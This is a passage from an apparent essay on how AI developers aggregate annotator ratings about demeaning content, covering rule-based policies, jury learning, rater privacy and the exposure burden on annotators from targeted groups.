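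Under a fixed rule, the developer would rule out the demeaning joke first and then ask all 90 annotators to choose between, for example, a joke about handwriting and one about waiting rooms. The policy's big advantage is that nobody has to identify the 20 prejudiced annotators, who would vote with the rest. Its weakness is that the rule has to describe what it forbids. A ban on every joke about Black doctors would also cover the ones Black doctors tell about their own working lives, while a ban on only explicit insults would let the white history month post through. Prejudiced annotators can also still affect the choice between permitted answers, as they did with the frank and vague ones.

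The last policy separates keeping a rating from acting on it. A developer might store all 90 choices, publish how divided the annotators were, and study the disagreement, but not let the choices decide whether the model may demean people. For a classifier, the developer can do this with jury learning or the targeted group's predicted ratings. With a standard reward model, the developer has to apply the limit when preparing the data. The record should also contain as little as possible about who gave each rating, since a leak could expose both the prejudiced annotators and the people who objected to them.

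### The burden on targeted groups

Most of these policies need members of targeted groups, such as Black annotators, to read attacks on themselves. Ziems and colleagues report that safety and moderation work often involves sustained exposure to toxic or disturbing material, which has serious implications for workers' mental health.

Better representation of a targeted group in the ratings can expose its annotators to more abuse. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts attacking Black people, each post needs five ratings, and 100 of the 1,000 annotators are Black. If the annotators share the work evenly, each reads 50 posts. If the developer reserves two ratings per post for Black annotators, each Black annotator reads 200 and each of the others reads about 33. If all five ratings must come from Black annotators, each Black annotator reads 500.

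Under a plain majority vote, annotators asked to draw on their lived experience may do the work and still be outvoted. The work doesn't necessarily give them any influence over the instructions either, which managers and clients often control. It would be unfair to treat that experience as expertise while giving them no more authority than a crowd worker.

A developer can reduce the number of attacks that members of the group read. Members could help write the rule and check difficult cases, with matching pay and authority, while other annotators apply it to the obvious ones. Fleisig and colleagues' method of predicting the group's ratings could also pick out the posts that members need to review. Each option shifts some of the judging to outsiders or software, which are more likely to miss a coded insult. The developer should at least let annotators refuse this material without losing other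 work, and pay them for the time they need to recover from it.
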